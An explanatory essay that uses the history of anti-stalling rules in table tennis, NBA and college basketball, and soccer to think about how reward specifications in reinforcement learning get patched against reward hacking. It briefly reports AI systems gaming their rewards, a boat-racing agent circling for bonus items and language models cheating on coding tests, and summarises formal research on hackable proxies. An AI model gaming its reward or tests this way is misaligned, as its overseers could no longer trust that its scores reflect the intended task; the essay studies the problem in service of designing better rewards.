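# What sports anti-stalling rule reforms teach about patching reward specifications

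## Stalling in sport and reward hacking in AI

Stalling in sport means using up time, within or at the edge of the rules, because the passing of time itself helps the side doing it. Governing bodies have fought it since at least the 1930s with clocks, penalties and new points systems. Reward hacking is a comparable problem in reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training AI in which a system tries actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. A system hacks its reward when it scores highly in a way its designer did not want. Designers respond roughly as governing bodies do, by issuing a patch, which is a change to the rules or rewards meant to stop a known exploit.

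### The longest point in table tennis

An old case from table tennis has all the stages that recur in other sports and in AI: an exploit, its detection, a patch, the players' response to the patch, and side effects.

At the 1936 world table tennis championships in Prague, Alojzy Ehrlich of Poland, ranked second in the world, met Farkas Paneth of Romania in the men's team event. Paneth was a well-known "chiseller", a player who pushes every ball back and waits for the other to miss. Ehrlich decided to do the same, so that Paneth would be too tired to win his other two matches. According to Diane Webb's *The long and the longer of it*, the first point took two hours and 12 minutes and more than 12,000 strokes. During it, Ehrlich changed hands when his arm tired, played a game of chess by calling out his moves, and made a sandwich from a loaf and a two-foot sausage. Webb warns that sources conflict,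 so these figures may not be exact.

The stalling was easy to detect. The International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF) called its delegates to a meeting over the loudspeakers, but had to hold it at courtside because Ehrlich, one of the players, was the Polish delegate. The officials proposed a draw, which both players refused. They also proposed five more minutes of play, but Ehrlich refused because he thought a longer match favoured his team. Only a handful of people were still watching at the end, down from about 3,500 at the start.

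A men's singles match between Michel Haguenauer of France and Marin of Romania went on even longer. After eight hours, with the score at 5–5 in the fifth game, officials improvised a patch, giving the players 20 minutes to finish or both would be eliminated. They played two points in that time, then got around the rule by tossing a coin for the match.

Webb writes that the ITTF had drafted a time limit for games by April 1936. In the text Martin Hughes quotes in *A Basic Table Tennis Rule*, the umpire awarded the game after 20 minutes to whoever was leading. If the scores were level, he allowed five more minutes in which the next point won. Table Tennis England's *From 1926 to 2026* dates the 20-minute limit to 1937, alongside a lower net and a ban on spinning the ball with the fingers at service. According to Webb, a harsher rule for the 1937 championships in Baden let the jury remove both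 players from the event if a best-of-five match ran past an hour and three-quarters.

The women's final that year reached the time limit. Ruth Aarons, an attacking player, could not get through Trude Pritzi's defence, and after 105 minutes, with the games at 1–1 and Aarons leading 19–16 in the third, the jury scratched them both. Aarons vowed never to play in the official world championships again, and never did. The championship had no winner until 2001, when the ITTF posthumously named the two joint champions. Officials also applied the limit unevenly. Pritzi's earlier match against Angelica Adelstein reputedly lasted over two hours, but neither player was scratched. The limit also created a flawed incentive, whether or not any player acted on it. A player who expects to lose gives up very little by letting time expire, because the opponent goes out too.

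For the 1938 championships in London, the ITTF went back to awarding the game to the leader after 20 minutes plus a short extension, with chess clocks at the tables. Webb's *A first English female champion, five host medals and iodine supplies* reports that umpires needed the rule only twice, but the crowd still whistled and catcalled through the long rallies of the women's final, which Pritzi won. The rule also gave a player with a narrow lead and a sound defence a reason to stall until time ran out. That incentive had not existed two years earlier, when Ehrlich played without a time limit.

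The mechanism now known as the expedite system was introduced only in 1961, although popular accounts often conflate it with the Prague match. In the version Hughes quotes, once a game had lasted 15 minutes, the server had the service and 12 further strokes to win the point, and if the opponent returned them all, the opponent scored. Under the present wording, in Table Tennis England's *The Laws of Table Tennis* (2026), the system starts after 10 minutes' play, or earlier if both sides ask, unless the players have already scored 18 points between them. The players then alternate serves, 13 correct returns win the receiver the point, and the system stays in force until the end of the match. This limits each rally to 26 strokes. The design is much better than its predecessors because running out the count always hurts the server, and each player has to serve every other point. Table Tennis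 Teacher's *The Expedite System in Table Tennis* describes a defensive player giving up her chopping style to attack as the receiver's count neared 13, which is the response the rule was meant to produce.

It is harder to say how much credit the rule deserves. Hughes reports that sponge-covered rackets, which spread from the 1950s, strengthened attacking play so much that few games reached the time limit anyway. Stalling was therefore already becoming less useful when the 1961 patch arrived.

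### When stalling pays

Most stalling is less unusual than Ehrlich's, and simple arithmetic explains it. Suppose a side is one goal ahead with six spells of play left, and in each spell each side has a 10 per cent chance of scoring (never both). If play goes on at normal pace, the leading side wins about 70 per cent of the time and loses about 8 per cent. If it wastes enough time that only two spells remain, it wins 83 per cent of the time and loses 1 per cent. It gives up its own scoring chances along with the opponent's, but still gains because it doesn't need another goal.

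When the scores are level, a draw results 39 per cent of the time with six spells and 66 per cent of the time with two, so a side that would be happy with a draw might also stall to run down the clock, while a side that is behind wants as much play as possible.

They also show how large a deterrent has to be. Suppose the referee punishes stalling by giving the opponent a goal, a severe penalty by the standards of most sports. A leader who is punished this way is level with two spells left and wins only 17 per cent of the time. Even so, a side that cares only about winning does better by stalling than by playing normally if the referee punishes stalling less than about one time in five. A severe penalty that referees hesitate to use may therefore deter stalling less than a mild one they always apply.

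Ehrlich's case differs because he had no lead to protect and no clock to run down. Delay helped him because Paneth's fatigue would carry over into other matches. In both cases, delay benefited one side, and the rules of play didn't penalize it.

### Rewards, policies and proxies

An RL system works through a task in steps. At each step, it takes an action based on its situation and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it learns in training for choosing actions. A policy can be random, for example going left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent. A policy's expected return is the total reward from a run, averaged over many runs, usually with later rewards counted for somewhat less. Training searches for policies with a higher expected return.

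The reward specification is the formula, model or test that the designer supplies to assign the reward. It is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a well-known example from a boat-racing video game, where the trained boat spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Language models that cheat on coding tests are a more recent case. The table tennis laws of 1936 were also a proxy. They counted points, while officials and spectators wanted a contest worth watching, and Ehrlich's pushing won points but was dreadful to watch.

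Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize hard for the measure.

Skalse and colleagues turned this into a formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. It is hackable if there are two available policies, A and B, such that

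J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) while J_true(A) < J_true(B),

where J is the expected return under each reward. Moving from B to A then looks like progress and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, because no set of rooms scores higher on it than another set while being worth less to the owner.

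That holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. A policy that cleans the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while one that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and is worth 1, so the policy with the higher proxy return is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies are normally hackable. Across the full set of policies, including those that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases: it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and random policies can shift those frequencies by tiny amounts in any direction. If the two rewards differ even slightly in their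 relative weights, they will therefore rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This remains true among policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, but if the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem has weaker implications for practice than it may seem to. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is that it gives a low score to an extremely good policy that training would never find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot also solve climate change. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

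*Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the strict definition as too restrictive. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some reference policy, and says hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true return than the reference policy already had. This definition seems to fit sport better. Counting points was a decent guide to good table tennis as long as people played in the ordinary way, but it failed when someone optimised against it by stalling. The later definition also leaves more hope for patches. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that, under the conditions of its theorem, a reward repaired by its method cannot lead to a policy worse than the reference policy.

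Under the strict definition, by contrast, the reward is almost always still hackable after a patch stops one exploit. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies, limiting how hard the system optimises, or abandoning reward optimisation.

### Kinds of patch

Some patches set a hard limit, a measurable bound with a fixed consequence, such as the expedite system's 13 returns or basketball's shot clock. A judged penalty relies on a referee, a human rater or a model to decide whether conduct is stalling or cheating, as when a soccer referee shows a yellow card to a goalkeeper who delays a goal kick. A payoff change alters what outcomes are worth but not which actions are permitted. For example, a league might raise the value of a win from two points to three. In RL, a cap on answer length is a hard limit, a second model that checks the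 first one's work for cheating is a judged penalty, and a small deduction for every step is a payoff change.

Real patches often combine types. The 1937 rule specified 105 minutes but let the jury decide whether to act, and it acted in only some matches. Lowering the net made attacking easier, which is a different kind of patch from the three above. An RL designer can do something similar by changing the environment but not the reward.

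No published study seems to have tested whether the history of anti-stalling rules in sport predicts how patches to AI reward specifications will turn out, so any answer is an inference from two separate records. There is reason to expect a link because in both fields someone writes down a measure, players or AI systems search for ways to score well on it, and whoever wrote the measure then amends it after seeing the result.

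There are serious reasons to doubt the comparison, though. Athletes read a new rule before they play under it, know what the officials intended, and sometimes mind being whistled at, whereas a policy in training changes only through further reward. Players can also toss a coin to escape a rule, or quit the championships, as Aarons did. An RL designer can rerun the training with a different reward and compare, but the ITTF had only one championships a year, and a new kind of racket confounded the results. To be useful to reward designers, the sports record would have to get particulars right, such as whether a hard limit ends stalling or moves it to a place the limit doesn't cover, and whether a penalty still works once officials find it too harsh to use.

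## Basketball's shot clock

In the National Basketball Association (NBA), the main US professional league, a team that gains the ball must shoot within 24 seconds or give it up. The league adopted this limit in 1954, after coaches found ways around several milder patches. American college basketball had much the same stalling problem but didn't adopt a limit until 1985, and then chose a much longer one. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much the length of the limit matters.

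### The 19–18 game

On 22 November 1950 the Fort Wayne Pistons played away to the Minneapolis Lakers, who had won three championships in three seasons. Murray Mendenhall, the Pistons' coach, had spent years failing to contain the Lakers' six-foot-nine centre, George Mikan. He told his players to hold the ball near midcourt until the Lakers came out from under the basket to guard them. According to Thornley, in *Minneapolis Lakers*, the Pistons did this for as long as three minutes at a time while a crowd of 7,021 booed and stamped. The Pistons won 19–18 with a shot in the last nine seconds. Basketball Reference's *Fort Wayne Pistons at Minneapolis Lakers Box Score, November 22, 1950* lists four baskets from 13 shots for the Pistons and four from 18 for the Lakers.

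The Pistons stalled even though they trailed at half-time and again after three quarters. A short game helps the weaker team because luck has less time to even out. If the stronger team wins 60 per cent of exchanges, it will be ahead about 98 per cent of the time after 101 exchanges, but only about 75 per cent of the time after 11. The Lakers could have gone after the ball, but their forward Vern Mikkelsen later recalled that they saw no point in it while they were ahead, so stalling suited both teams for long stretches.

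Mendenhall defended the stall by saying, "We won, didn't we?" Dick Cullum, a Minneapolis columnist, agreed that a team's first duty was to try to win and that stalling was Fort Wayne's best chance. Maurice Podoloff, the league's president, complained that the teams had ignored the fans' interests.

Popular accounts often credit this game with producing the shot clock, but Thornley points out that a shot clock was not among the several rule changes the league discussed at a meeting that week. The teams reportedly settled on a "gentleman's agreement" not to stall like that again. No NBA team stalled for a whole game again, but stalling near the end of games remained common for the next four years.

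### Freezing and fouling

Late in a game, the leading team would pass the ball around without shooting, and the trailing team would foul on purpose to get it back. Snopes' *The Origins of Basketball's 24-Second Shot Clock* (2006) cites reports that the last four minutes sometimes took half an hour.

The fouling made sense because conceding one free throw gave up slightly fewer points on average than letting the opponents shoot. NBA teams made about 37 per cent of their shots in 1953–54, so a two-point attempt was worth roughly 0.74 points, while a one-point free throw went in about 70 per cent of the time. The fouling team also got the ball back with time still to play. Against opponents who had no intention of shooting, fouling was often the only way to get the ball.

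The league's first patches aimed at the fouls. Gross (1955), in *What’s Wrong with Big-Time Basketball, 1955*, lists four that coaches had already beaten:

- After a late foul, a jump ball had to be between men of similar size. Without this, a team could presumably have a tall player foul a short one and then win the jump. Barry's Tickets' *NBA rule changes over the years* dates a rule on jump-ball pairings to 1952–53.
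- A foul in the backcourt cost two free throws.
- A deliberate foul also cost two.
- A team got possession when its opponents fouled for the third time in the third or fourth period.

The league tried out the possession rule one night in 1952 at Madison Square Garden, after Podoloff had visited both dressing rooms and urged everyone to behave. The rule seemed to work well. The referees called only 23 fouls all game, ten of them in the second half, when the rule applied. But referee Phil Fox told reporters that the coaches were already thinking about how to beat it. A week later, the Boston Celtics and New York Knicks took 67 minutes to play the last 14 minutes of a game, and 38 of the 56 points in that stretch came from free throws. The coaches had decided that it was still worth giving up one free throw for a chance at two points. Podoloff polled the owners and coaches about dropping the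 rule, found no agreement, and kept it for the season.

In 1952–53 the owners also adopted an "honor system", in which coaches promised to stop telling players to foul. Breaking the promise carried no penalty, and the fouling went on through the playoffs. The gentleman's agreement of 1950 had worked much better, probably because a whole-game stall was rare and impossible to disguise, while a deliberate foul was useful in any close game and looked much like an accidental one.

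Gross was hostile to the owners, whom he called "boobs", and he doesn't explain how coaches got around most of the rules, but the general reason the patches failed is easy to understand. They changed the penalty for a foul, or what happened after it, but the leading team could still hold the ball for as long as it liked, so the trailing team had no better option than to foul.

### Why 24 seconds

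Danny Biasone, who owned the Syracuse Nationals, had lobbied for a time limit for years. NCC News also credits his general manager, Leo Ferris, and reports that the two tested the idea in a scrimmage at a Syracuse vocational school in 1954. Biasone's account of the number, which Golden Basketball Magazine's *NBA Finals* quotes, is that he looked up the box scores of games he had enjoyed, where nobody had stalled, and noticed that each team took about 60 shots. A game lasts 48 minutes, or 2,880 seconds, so

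2,880 seconds ÷ 120 shots = 24 seconds per shot.

The Philippine news site Bandera puts the 1953–54 NBA average at 150.7 shots per game for both teams combined, or one every 19 seconds. StatMuse's *worst nba team in 1954* fits that figure, with three of the weakest teams taking between 71 and 77 shots each per game. The average of 120 that NCC News gives therefore can't be right. Either Biasone liked slower games than most or his count was rough.

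The calculation also treats an average as a maximum. Teams that must shoot within 24 seconds, and often shoot sooner, will usually take more than 120 shots a game between them. In the clock's first season, they shot about once every 17 seconds.

Neither flaw mattered much, because the limit only had to fall somewhere between the 19 seconds of a normal possession and the three minutes of a stall. Working from games he liked also gave Biasone a number that left most ordinary play alone. If he had started from the worst games and tried to prevent them, a limit of one or two minutes would have seemed adequate, and teams could still have stalled a fair amount. Anyone setting a token limit on AI answers could likewise start with the lengths of answers that people found good.

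League officials announced that all nine coaches approved of the clock, but Gross reported that Knicks coach Joe Lapchick had told his owner he was against it, and that the owner voted for it anyway. Gross thought the league would probably drop the rule before his article appeared.

### The first season with the clock

Scoring rose from 79.5 points per team in 1953–54 to 93.1 in 1954–55, according to NCC News. Teams were shooting sooner, but Bandera reports that their accuracy rose slightly, from 37.2 to 38.5 per cent, as shots by both teams combined rose from 150.7 to 172.8 a game.

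In these figures, field goals account for about 10.5 of the extra 13.6 points per team, so the other three must have come from free throws. That increase in free-throw points is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of the clock, because the league had said its purpose was to cut deliberate fouling, and Golden Basketball Magazine reports that teams committed far fewer fouls.

A second rule change probably explains at least part of the discrepancy. According to a history of the rules by the ticket seller Barry's Tickets, the NBA added penalty free throws in the same season, awarded once a team had committed six fouls in a quarter. If an ordinary foul now gave the opponent two free throws instead of one, the expected points it gave up rose from about 0.7 to about 1.4, well above the value of the shot it prevented. Total free throws could therefore rise even while fouls fell.

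The shot clock needed a rule like the foul limit alongside it. The clock removed the main reason for fouling, because the trailing team would now get the ball back within 24 seconds anyway. But a defence could still have fouled throughout the game to prevent shots, giving up only one free throw each time. The foul limit dealt with that problem, though without the clock it would have made stalling even easier for a team with a lead.

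Because both rules arrived together, season totals can't separate their effects. Mikan had also retired, and the Baltimore Bullets, the worst team of the previous season, folded after 14 games, which the league deleted from its records. Those events can't explain a 17 per cent rise in scoring, but nobody can say exactly how much of it the clock caused.

The public seems to have approved of the shot clock. Average NBA attendance rose from barely 3,500 in 1953–54 to 4,500 two seasons later, according to Frank Fitzpatrick's 2013 book on the 1985 college championship. Podoloff called the rule the salvation of professional basketball.

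The 1955 finals went to a seventh game between Biasone's Nationals and the Pistons, who had scored only 19 points in a 1950 game by stalling. The Pistons led 41–24 in the second quarter and lost 92–91. Biasone said afterwards that under the old rules the Pistons would have stalled, and a flurry of fouls would have followed. He was hardly neutral, but a 17-point lead was the kind that teams used to protect by stalling. The game still had 57 fouls and 83 free throws.

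### College basketball and the four corners

From the start, college rules had included a penalty for stalling that depended on the umpire's judgment. James Naismith's original rules, reprinted in the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA)'s *Rules History*, required the umpire to call a foul on any side that "persists in delaying the game". In 1932–33 the rulemakers added a ten-second limit for bringing the ball past midcourt, specifically to reduce stalling, but teams could still stall after crossing midcourt. In December 1973 Temple, the weaker team, held the ball for 32 of the 40 minutes at Tennessee and lost 11–6.

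Strong teams gained more from stalling. North Carolina's coach, Dean Smith, made famous a late-game stall called the four corners, in which his players spread out across the court and kept passing to whoever was free. If the defenders stayed back, time ran down. If they came out to challenge, they left someone open near the basket or risked a foul. Between 1966 and 1972, North Carolina used the tactic to protect a lead in 107 games and won 105 of them. Many of those leads would have held up anyway, so the record doesn't show how many wins the tactic added.

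In 1980 it seemed that stalling in college basketball might decline without a shot clock. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shooting clock for colleges?* reported that coaches had split about evenly on a clock a few years earlier, but now opposed it by seven to one because defences had learned to handle the four corners stall. Ed Steitz, secretary of the NCAA rules committee, warned against changing rules because of isolated games. He said the committee's data from thousands of games a week mattered more.

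Sports Illustrated's *It Will Be One Testy Season* reported in 1982 that scoring had fallen for seven straight seasons, to 135 points a game for both teams combined, and that shots had dropped from 139 a game in 1973 to 111. Stalling caused only part of the decline. Much of it came from more careful play, as players waited for better shots and zone defences took longer to break down.

A single televised game changed opinion, though. In the final of the 1982 Atlantic Coast Conference tournament, North Carolina sat on a one-point lead over Virginia for most of the last seven minutes and won 47–45. Virginia's coach refused to bring his players out of their zone even though they were losing, so whatever defences had learned by 1980 didn't help. Steitz's phone rang for three days, and he said that no other game in his 25 years on the committee had caused such a clamour for a clock.

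The Sun Belt Conference had already tried a 45-second clock, which it adopted after its 1978 tournament final ended 22–20. According to Sports Illustrated's *A College Basketball Shot Clock Is a Timer Whose Time Has Truly Come*, teams took 95 per cent of their shots within 29 seconds, and referees called only 19 violations in 164 games. The magazine argued that a clock would also replace the clumsy existing rules, which required referees to count seconds, judge distances between players and decide whether there was enough action.

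The magazine overstated its evidence on scoring. Sun Belt games averaged 141.8 points, about 20 more than games in the Atlantic Coast Conference and the Big Ten, but those were slow leagues, and the national average was only about seven points below the Sun Belt's. Sun Belt games also had fewer shots than the national average, 104 a game (17,085 in 164 games) compared with 111. The trial showed that a 45-second clock could prevent the worst games without disturbing the rest, but not that it made teams shoot more.

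In 1982–83, twelve conferences experimented with a shot clock, a three-point shot or both, using six versions of the clock. Duke's coach, Mike Krzyzewski, suggested that a 45-second clock might even slow the game down, because teams would use up 30 or 35 seconds before looking for a shot. Judging by the Sun Belt figures, teams usually looked for a shot sooner than that.

Opponents argued more convincingly that a clock would take away underdogs' best chance of an upset, which was to shorten the game as Fort Wayne had. Smith agreed that a clock would favour talented teams like his own, but he still supported experimenting with it.

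In April 1984 the rules committee voted 8–5 for a national shot clock, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. Some members wanted the clock turned off for the last two minutes. The 1985 NCAA tournament therefore had no shot clock, although 23 leagues had used one during the season, and Villanova, a patient team with ten losses, beat Georgetown in the final. The missing vote may have decided the championship, as Fitzpatrick suggests, but by his own account Villanova held the ball for 45 seconds or longer only twice in that game.

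### From 45 seconds to 30

The NCAA introduced a 45-second shot clock in 1985–86 and cut it to 35 seconds in 1993–94 and 30 in 2015–16. The effect of the 45-second clock is hard to assess because the NCAA added the three-point shot a year later. After the cut to 35 seconds, scoring rose from 73.6 to 75.0 points per team, about 2 per cent, according to Bleacher Report's *Why Is Scoring Down in College Basketball?*

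The gain didn't last. By February 2013, with the clock still at 35 seconds, teams were averaging slightly under 68 points, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *College ball is missing the points* (2013). That was almost exactly the same as in 1981–82, before the national clock and the three-point shot. Ken Pomeroy, a basketball statistician, expected a cut to 30 seconds to raise scoring slightly, but he also told Bleacher Report that a shorter clock helps the defence on each possession. Teams get more attempts but have less time to find a good one. When the NCAA made the cut, it changed several other rules in the same year, including those on timeouts and collisions near the basket.

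College shot clocks probably had less effect than the NBA's because they were looser. NBA teams were shooting about every 19 seconds in 1953–54, so a 24-second limit affected many possessions. College teams shot about every 22 seconds in 1981–82, and a 45-second limit was about twice that. It could stop a team from holding the ball for seven minutes, but it couldn't do much about teams that were just playing carefully.

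The three-point shot gave weaker teams back some of the chance of an upset that the shot clock had taken away. Long shots are another way for an underdog to get lucky, and they don't require stalling. The Seattle Times' *College Basketball History* describes Kentucky coming back from 31 points down in the last 15 minutes to beat Louisiana State in 1994, making 12 three-pointers on the way.

### What teams could still do

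The shot clock shortened stalling but didn't end it. As early as the second game of the 1955 finals, Syracuse used nearly all of its 24 seconds before taking the shot that settled the game. Cliff Ellis, a Sun Belt coach, said the 45-second version "doesn't let you freeze, but it lets you tease". A team that is ahead can still waste most of every possession, and a team with the ball at the end of a period can hold it for the last shot.

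The rule for resetting the clock also mattered. At first the college clock went back to 45 seconds as soon as a shot left the player's hand, so even a hopeless shot gave the team more time. From 1991–92 the clock reset only if the ball hit the rim. A team that recovered its own miss then got the full time again, a generous amount for players already near the basket. The NBA cut that reset to 14 seconds in 2018, and the colleges cut theirs to 20 a year later.

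Deliberate fouling proved harder to get rid of. A trailing team still gains by stopping the game clock and getting the ball back sooner, and the colleges kept changing the penalty. In 1983–84 the NCAA awarded two free throws for common fouls in the last two minutes once a team was over its foul allowance, then withdrew the rule after a month. From 1987–88 the penalty for an intentional foul was two free throws and possession, which was severe enough to make the tactic pointless. But the referee had to judge intent, and a defender could make the foul look like an attempt to get the ball.

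NBA teams also used fouls to choose which opponent shot. A player who makes half his free throws averages one point from two attempts, so fouling him helps the defence whenever his team would normally score more than one point per possession. Bleacher Report's *NBA must outlaw hack a Shaq tactic once and for all* traces the league's response to 1967 and Wilt Chamberlain, a dominant centre and a terrible free-throw shooter. If a defender committed a foul away from the ball in the last two minutes of the game, the other team could pick any player on the floor to take one free throw, and then kept possession. This removed the incentive only for those two minutes, so teams fouled earlier, most famously against Shaquille O'Neal. In 2016 the NBA extended the rule to the last two minutes of every quarter.

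Defenders also learned to grab an opponent at the start of a fast break. This carried almost no penalty until a team had used up its foul allowance, and it spoiled some of the quick play that the shot clock had encouraged. Since the 2022–23 season, the NBA has given the fouled team a free throw and let it keep the ball. The rule doesn't apply in the last two minutes of the game, when trailing teams still foul to stop the game clock, much as they did in 1952.

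## Soccer's rules against time-wasting, from the back-pass to the 2026 countdowns

Soccer's clock keeps running when play stops, and the referee adds time at the end of each half to make up for it. A team that is ahead therefore gains from any delay that the referee doesn't add back in full. *Time‑wasting is spoiling soccer so what can be done to stop it?*, by Singleton, Butler and Butler, traces added time to 1891 and reports that FIFA, the sport's world governing body, aims for the ball to be in play for 60 minutes a match. In two matches in the 2025–26 season of the Premier League, England's top division, the ball was in play for barely 45 minutes.

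For most of soccer's history, the rules against stalling dealt mainly with the goalkeeper, the only player who can hold the ball while opponents are barred from taking it.

### The back-pass

The earliest limits on goalkeepers counted steps. According to Nachspielzeiten's *The back-pass rule*, a goalkeeper with the ball in his hands could take two steps from 1886 and four from 1931. Steps were a poor proxy for time because a goalkeeper could hold the ball without moving. He could also roll it to a defender and get it back.

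In 1981, the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of soccer, considered whether passing back to the goalkeeper was time-wasting and decided it wasn't, because opponents had the right to go after the ball. But they had little chance of winning it once the goalkeeper had picked it up. By the 1990 World Cup, teams with a lead were constantly passing back to their goalkeepers. 99% Invisible's *Unsure Footing* repeats a story that somebody added up how long Ireland's goalkeeper held the ball against Egypt and got six minutes, about 7 per cent of the match.

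Denmark did the same in the 1992 European Championship final. An ESPN article that GhanaSoccernet republished describes the German striker Jürgen Klinsmann jogging after the ball, knowing that the Danish goalkeeper, Peter Schmeichel, would pick it up.

FIFA had already tried out a ban on handling back-passes at the 1991 under-17 World Cup. The IFAB liked the results, and the general ban took effect straight after the European Championship. When a player "deliberately kicks the ball to his own goalkeeper", the goalkeeper may not touch it with his hands. If he does, the opponents get an indirect free kick, from which they can score only after a second player has touched the ball.

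The back-pass ban removed the easiest way of getting the ball to the goalkeeper, but it did not limit how long he could hold it. It is an example of what Skalse and colleagues call limiting the available policies.

Within weeks, the Nottingham Forest defender Brian Laws got around the back-pass ban, which covered only kicks, by kneeling down and heading the ball to his goalkeeper in a pre-season tournament. Within days FIFA announced that obvious attempts to exploit loopholes would count as unsporting behaviour. The IFAB put this in writing in 1993, making it misconduct to use a "deliberate trick" to get around the ban and giving the other side an indirect free kick. In 1997 it added that a player who tried a trick while taking a free kick would get a yellow card and have to retake the kick.

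The clause requires referees to judge intent, which basketball referees found hard with deliberate fouls. It is much easier here, because a defender has no ordinary reason to kneel to head a ball he could kick. The clause also covers tricks nobody has thought of yet, and it still allows normal headers to the goalkeeper.

The ban caused a lot of trouble at first. Less than an hour into the 1992 Olympic tournament, the first official competition to use it, Italy's goalkeeper handled a back-pass and the United States scored from the free kick. English goalkeepers had hardly trained with their feet, and many responded to a back-pass by kicking the ball as far away as they could, often into the stands. These clearances did nothing to keep the ball in play, and the television commentator Andy Gray doubted that they were an improvement.

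Goalkeepers then learned to pass or lost their places to others who could. Teams eventually used the goalkeeper as an extra passer when building attacks, a role FIFA said it had never really foreseen. The ban stopped goalkeepers from picking up a deliberate kick from a teammate, but they could still take their time with a ball they had caught. 99% Invisible therefore greatly overstates the effect when it concludes that the ban did away with time-wasting completely.

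In 2019 a change to the goal-kick law opened a new way around the back-pass ban. Previously, a goal kick had to leave the penalty area before it was in play. From the 2019–20 season, it was in play as soon as it was kicked and moved. A goalkeeper could now lob the goal kick to a nearby teammate, who headed it back into the goalkeeper's hands. A headed return doesn't break the letter of the ban, but it looks a lot like a deliberate trick, and people argued about whether it was legal. Nachspielzeiten points out that players used much the same move before 1938, when the ball didn't have to leave the area either, so anyone who knew the history could have predicted it.

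### Six seconds, then eight

In 2000 the IFAB replaced the four-step limit with a six-second limit on how long goalkeepers could hold the ball. The new limit measured time directly, but goalkeepers ignored it and referees rarely enforced it. Some goalkeepers held the ball for more than 20 seconds.

IFAB's *Goalkeepers controlling the ball with their hand(s)/arm(s)* (2025) attributes the problem to the punishment, an indirect free kick inside the penalty area. Referees and others thought it unfair to give the attackers a very good chance to score for an offence committed when they neither had the ball nor could win it. The free kick was also awkward to manage, because getting both teams into position so close to goal usually disrupted the game more than the goalkeeper had.

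A severe penalty can do little to deter time-wasting if referees rarely give it. Suppose that an indirect free kick in the area led to a goal one time in five, but that referees gave one for only one offence in a hundred. The goalkeeper's side would then concede an average of 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 goals per offence. If a corner kick led to a goal only one time in 30 but referees always gave it, the side would concede about 0.033 goals per offence, roughly 17 times as many.

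The IFAB made this kind of trade in March 2025. It raised the limit to eight seconds, cut the penalty to a corner kick, and told referees to enforce the rule strictly, counting down the last five seconds with a raised hand.

It chose eight seconds after studying how long goalkeepers held the ball. Those who wanted to start a counter-attack released it within four seconds. Those who took between five and eight seconds usually wanted to release it but couldn't find a teammate or had someone in the way. Those who held it longer than eight seconds were deliberately slowing the game. The old six-second limit therefore fell within a range where most of the delay was innocent, which probably made referees less willing to enforce it. Like Biasone's 24-second limit, the new one didn't affect most ordinary play.

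Goalkeepers often catch the ball, fall to the ground for no reason and stay there. The IFAB also anticipated that they could use this to get around the rule, so the count starts when the referee thinks the goalkeeper has clear control of the ball, whether or not he is standing.

Before adopting the rule, the IFAB ran trials in 419 competitive matches, with independent observers timing the goalkeepers. In 179 matches in Malta, no goalkeeper held the ball for more than eight seconds. In 160 matches in England and 80 in Italy, it happened five times, always towards the end of a match. The IFAB's trials usually last two years, but it decided it didn't need to wait that long.

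Goalkeepers had openly ignored the old rule, but trials of its replacement recorded only five offences in over 400 matches. The trials changed the limit, the penalty, the countdown and the strictness of enforcement all at once, so they can't show which change mattered most. Some trials used a throw-in as the penalty instead of a corner. The IFAB preferred the corner because participants thought it a stronger deterrent, but it published no comparison of how goalkeepers behaved under each. In surveys of coaches, goalkeepers and referees, 87.6 per cent found the countdown helpful, and 63.7 per cent thought the change as a whole had improved the game. A visible count warns the goalkeeper, prompts teammates to get free, and makes it hard for anyone to complain that the referee counted too fast.

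The Premier League's *What's new in 2025/26* describes rising penalties for goalkeepers who repeatedly break the eight-second rule. The first offence gives the opponents a corner, the second a corner and the goalkeeper a warning, and the third brings a yellow card. In August 2026, the Irish Examiner's *Law changes for the new Premier League season* reported that the rule had been well received in its first season.

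### Adding the time back

While the IFAB was working on goalkeepers, FIFA tried to deter time-wasting more generally by having referees add back the lost time. If they add back every second, a team gains no time by wasting it. This is close to a payoff change, since players may still dawdle but should get less out of it.

At the 2022 World Cup, FIFA told referees to add the time lost to goals, injuries, substitutions and other stoppages much more accurately. Stoppage time had averaged six and a half minutes a match in 2018, according to Newsday. England's 6–2 win over Iran in 2022 had more than 27 minutes, partly because Iran's goalkeeper was concussed. FIFA's *Collina* (2022) put the average time the ball was in play at nearly 59 minutes.

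The Premier League took a similar approach in 2023–24, and time in play rose from 54 minutes 57 seconds a match to 58 minutes 10 seconds. But *New rule changes in soccer are speeding up play* (Caley, 2026) finds that the approach did little to reduce delays. Matches got longer, and the pace of play kept slowing.

One reason may be that referees didn't measure all delays in the same way. According to a table in the Premier League's *Updates for season 2024/2025* (2024), they had to add the exact time lost to substitutions, injuries, red cards and video reviews, but an allowance "based on match events" for slow goal kicks and other delayed restarts. That left the amount to the referee, so a team that spent an extra ten seconds on a throw-in could reasonably hope that not all of it would be added back.

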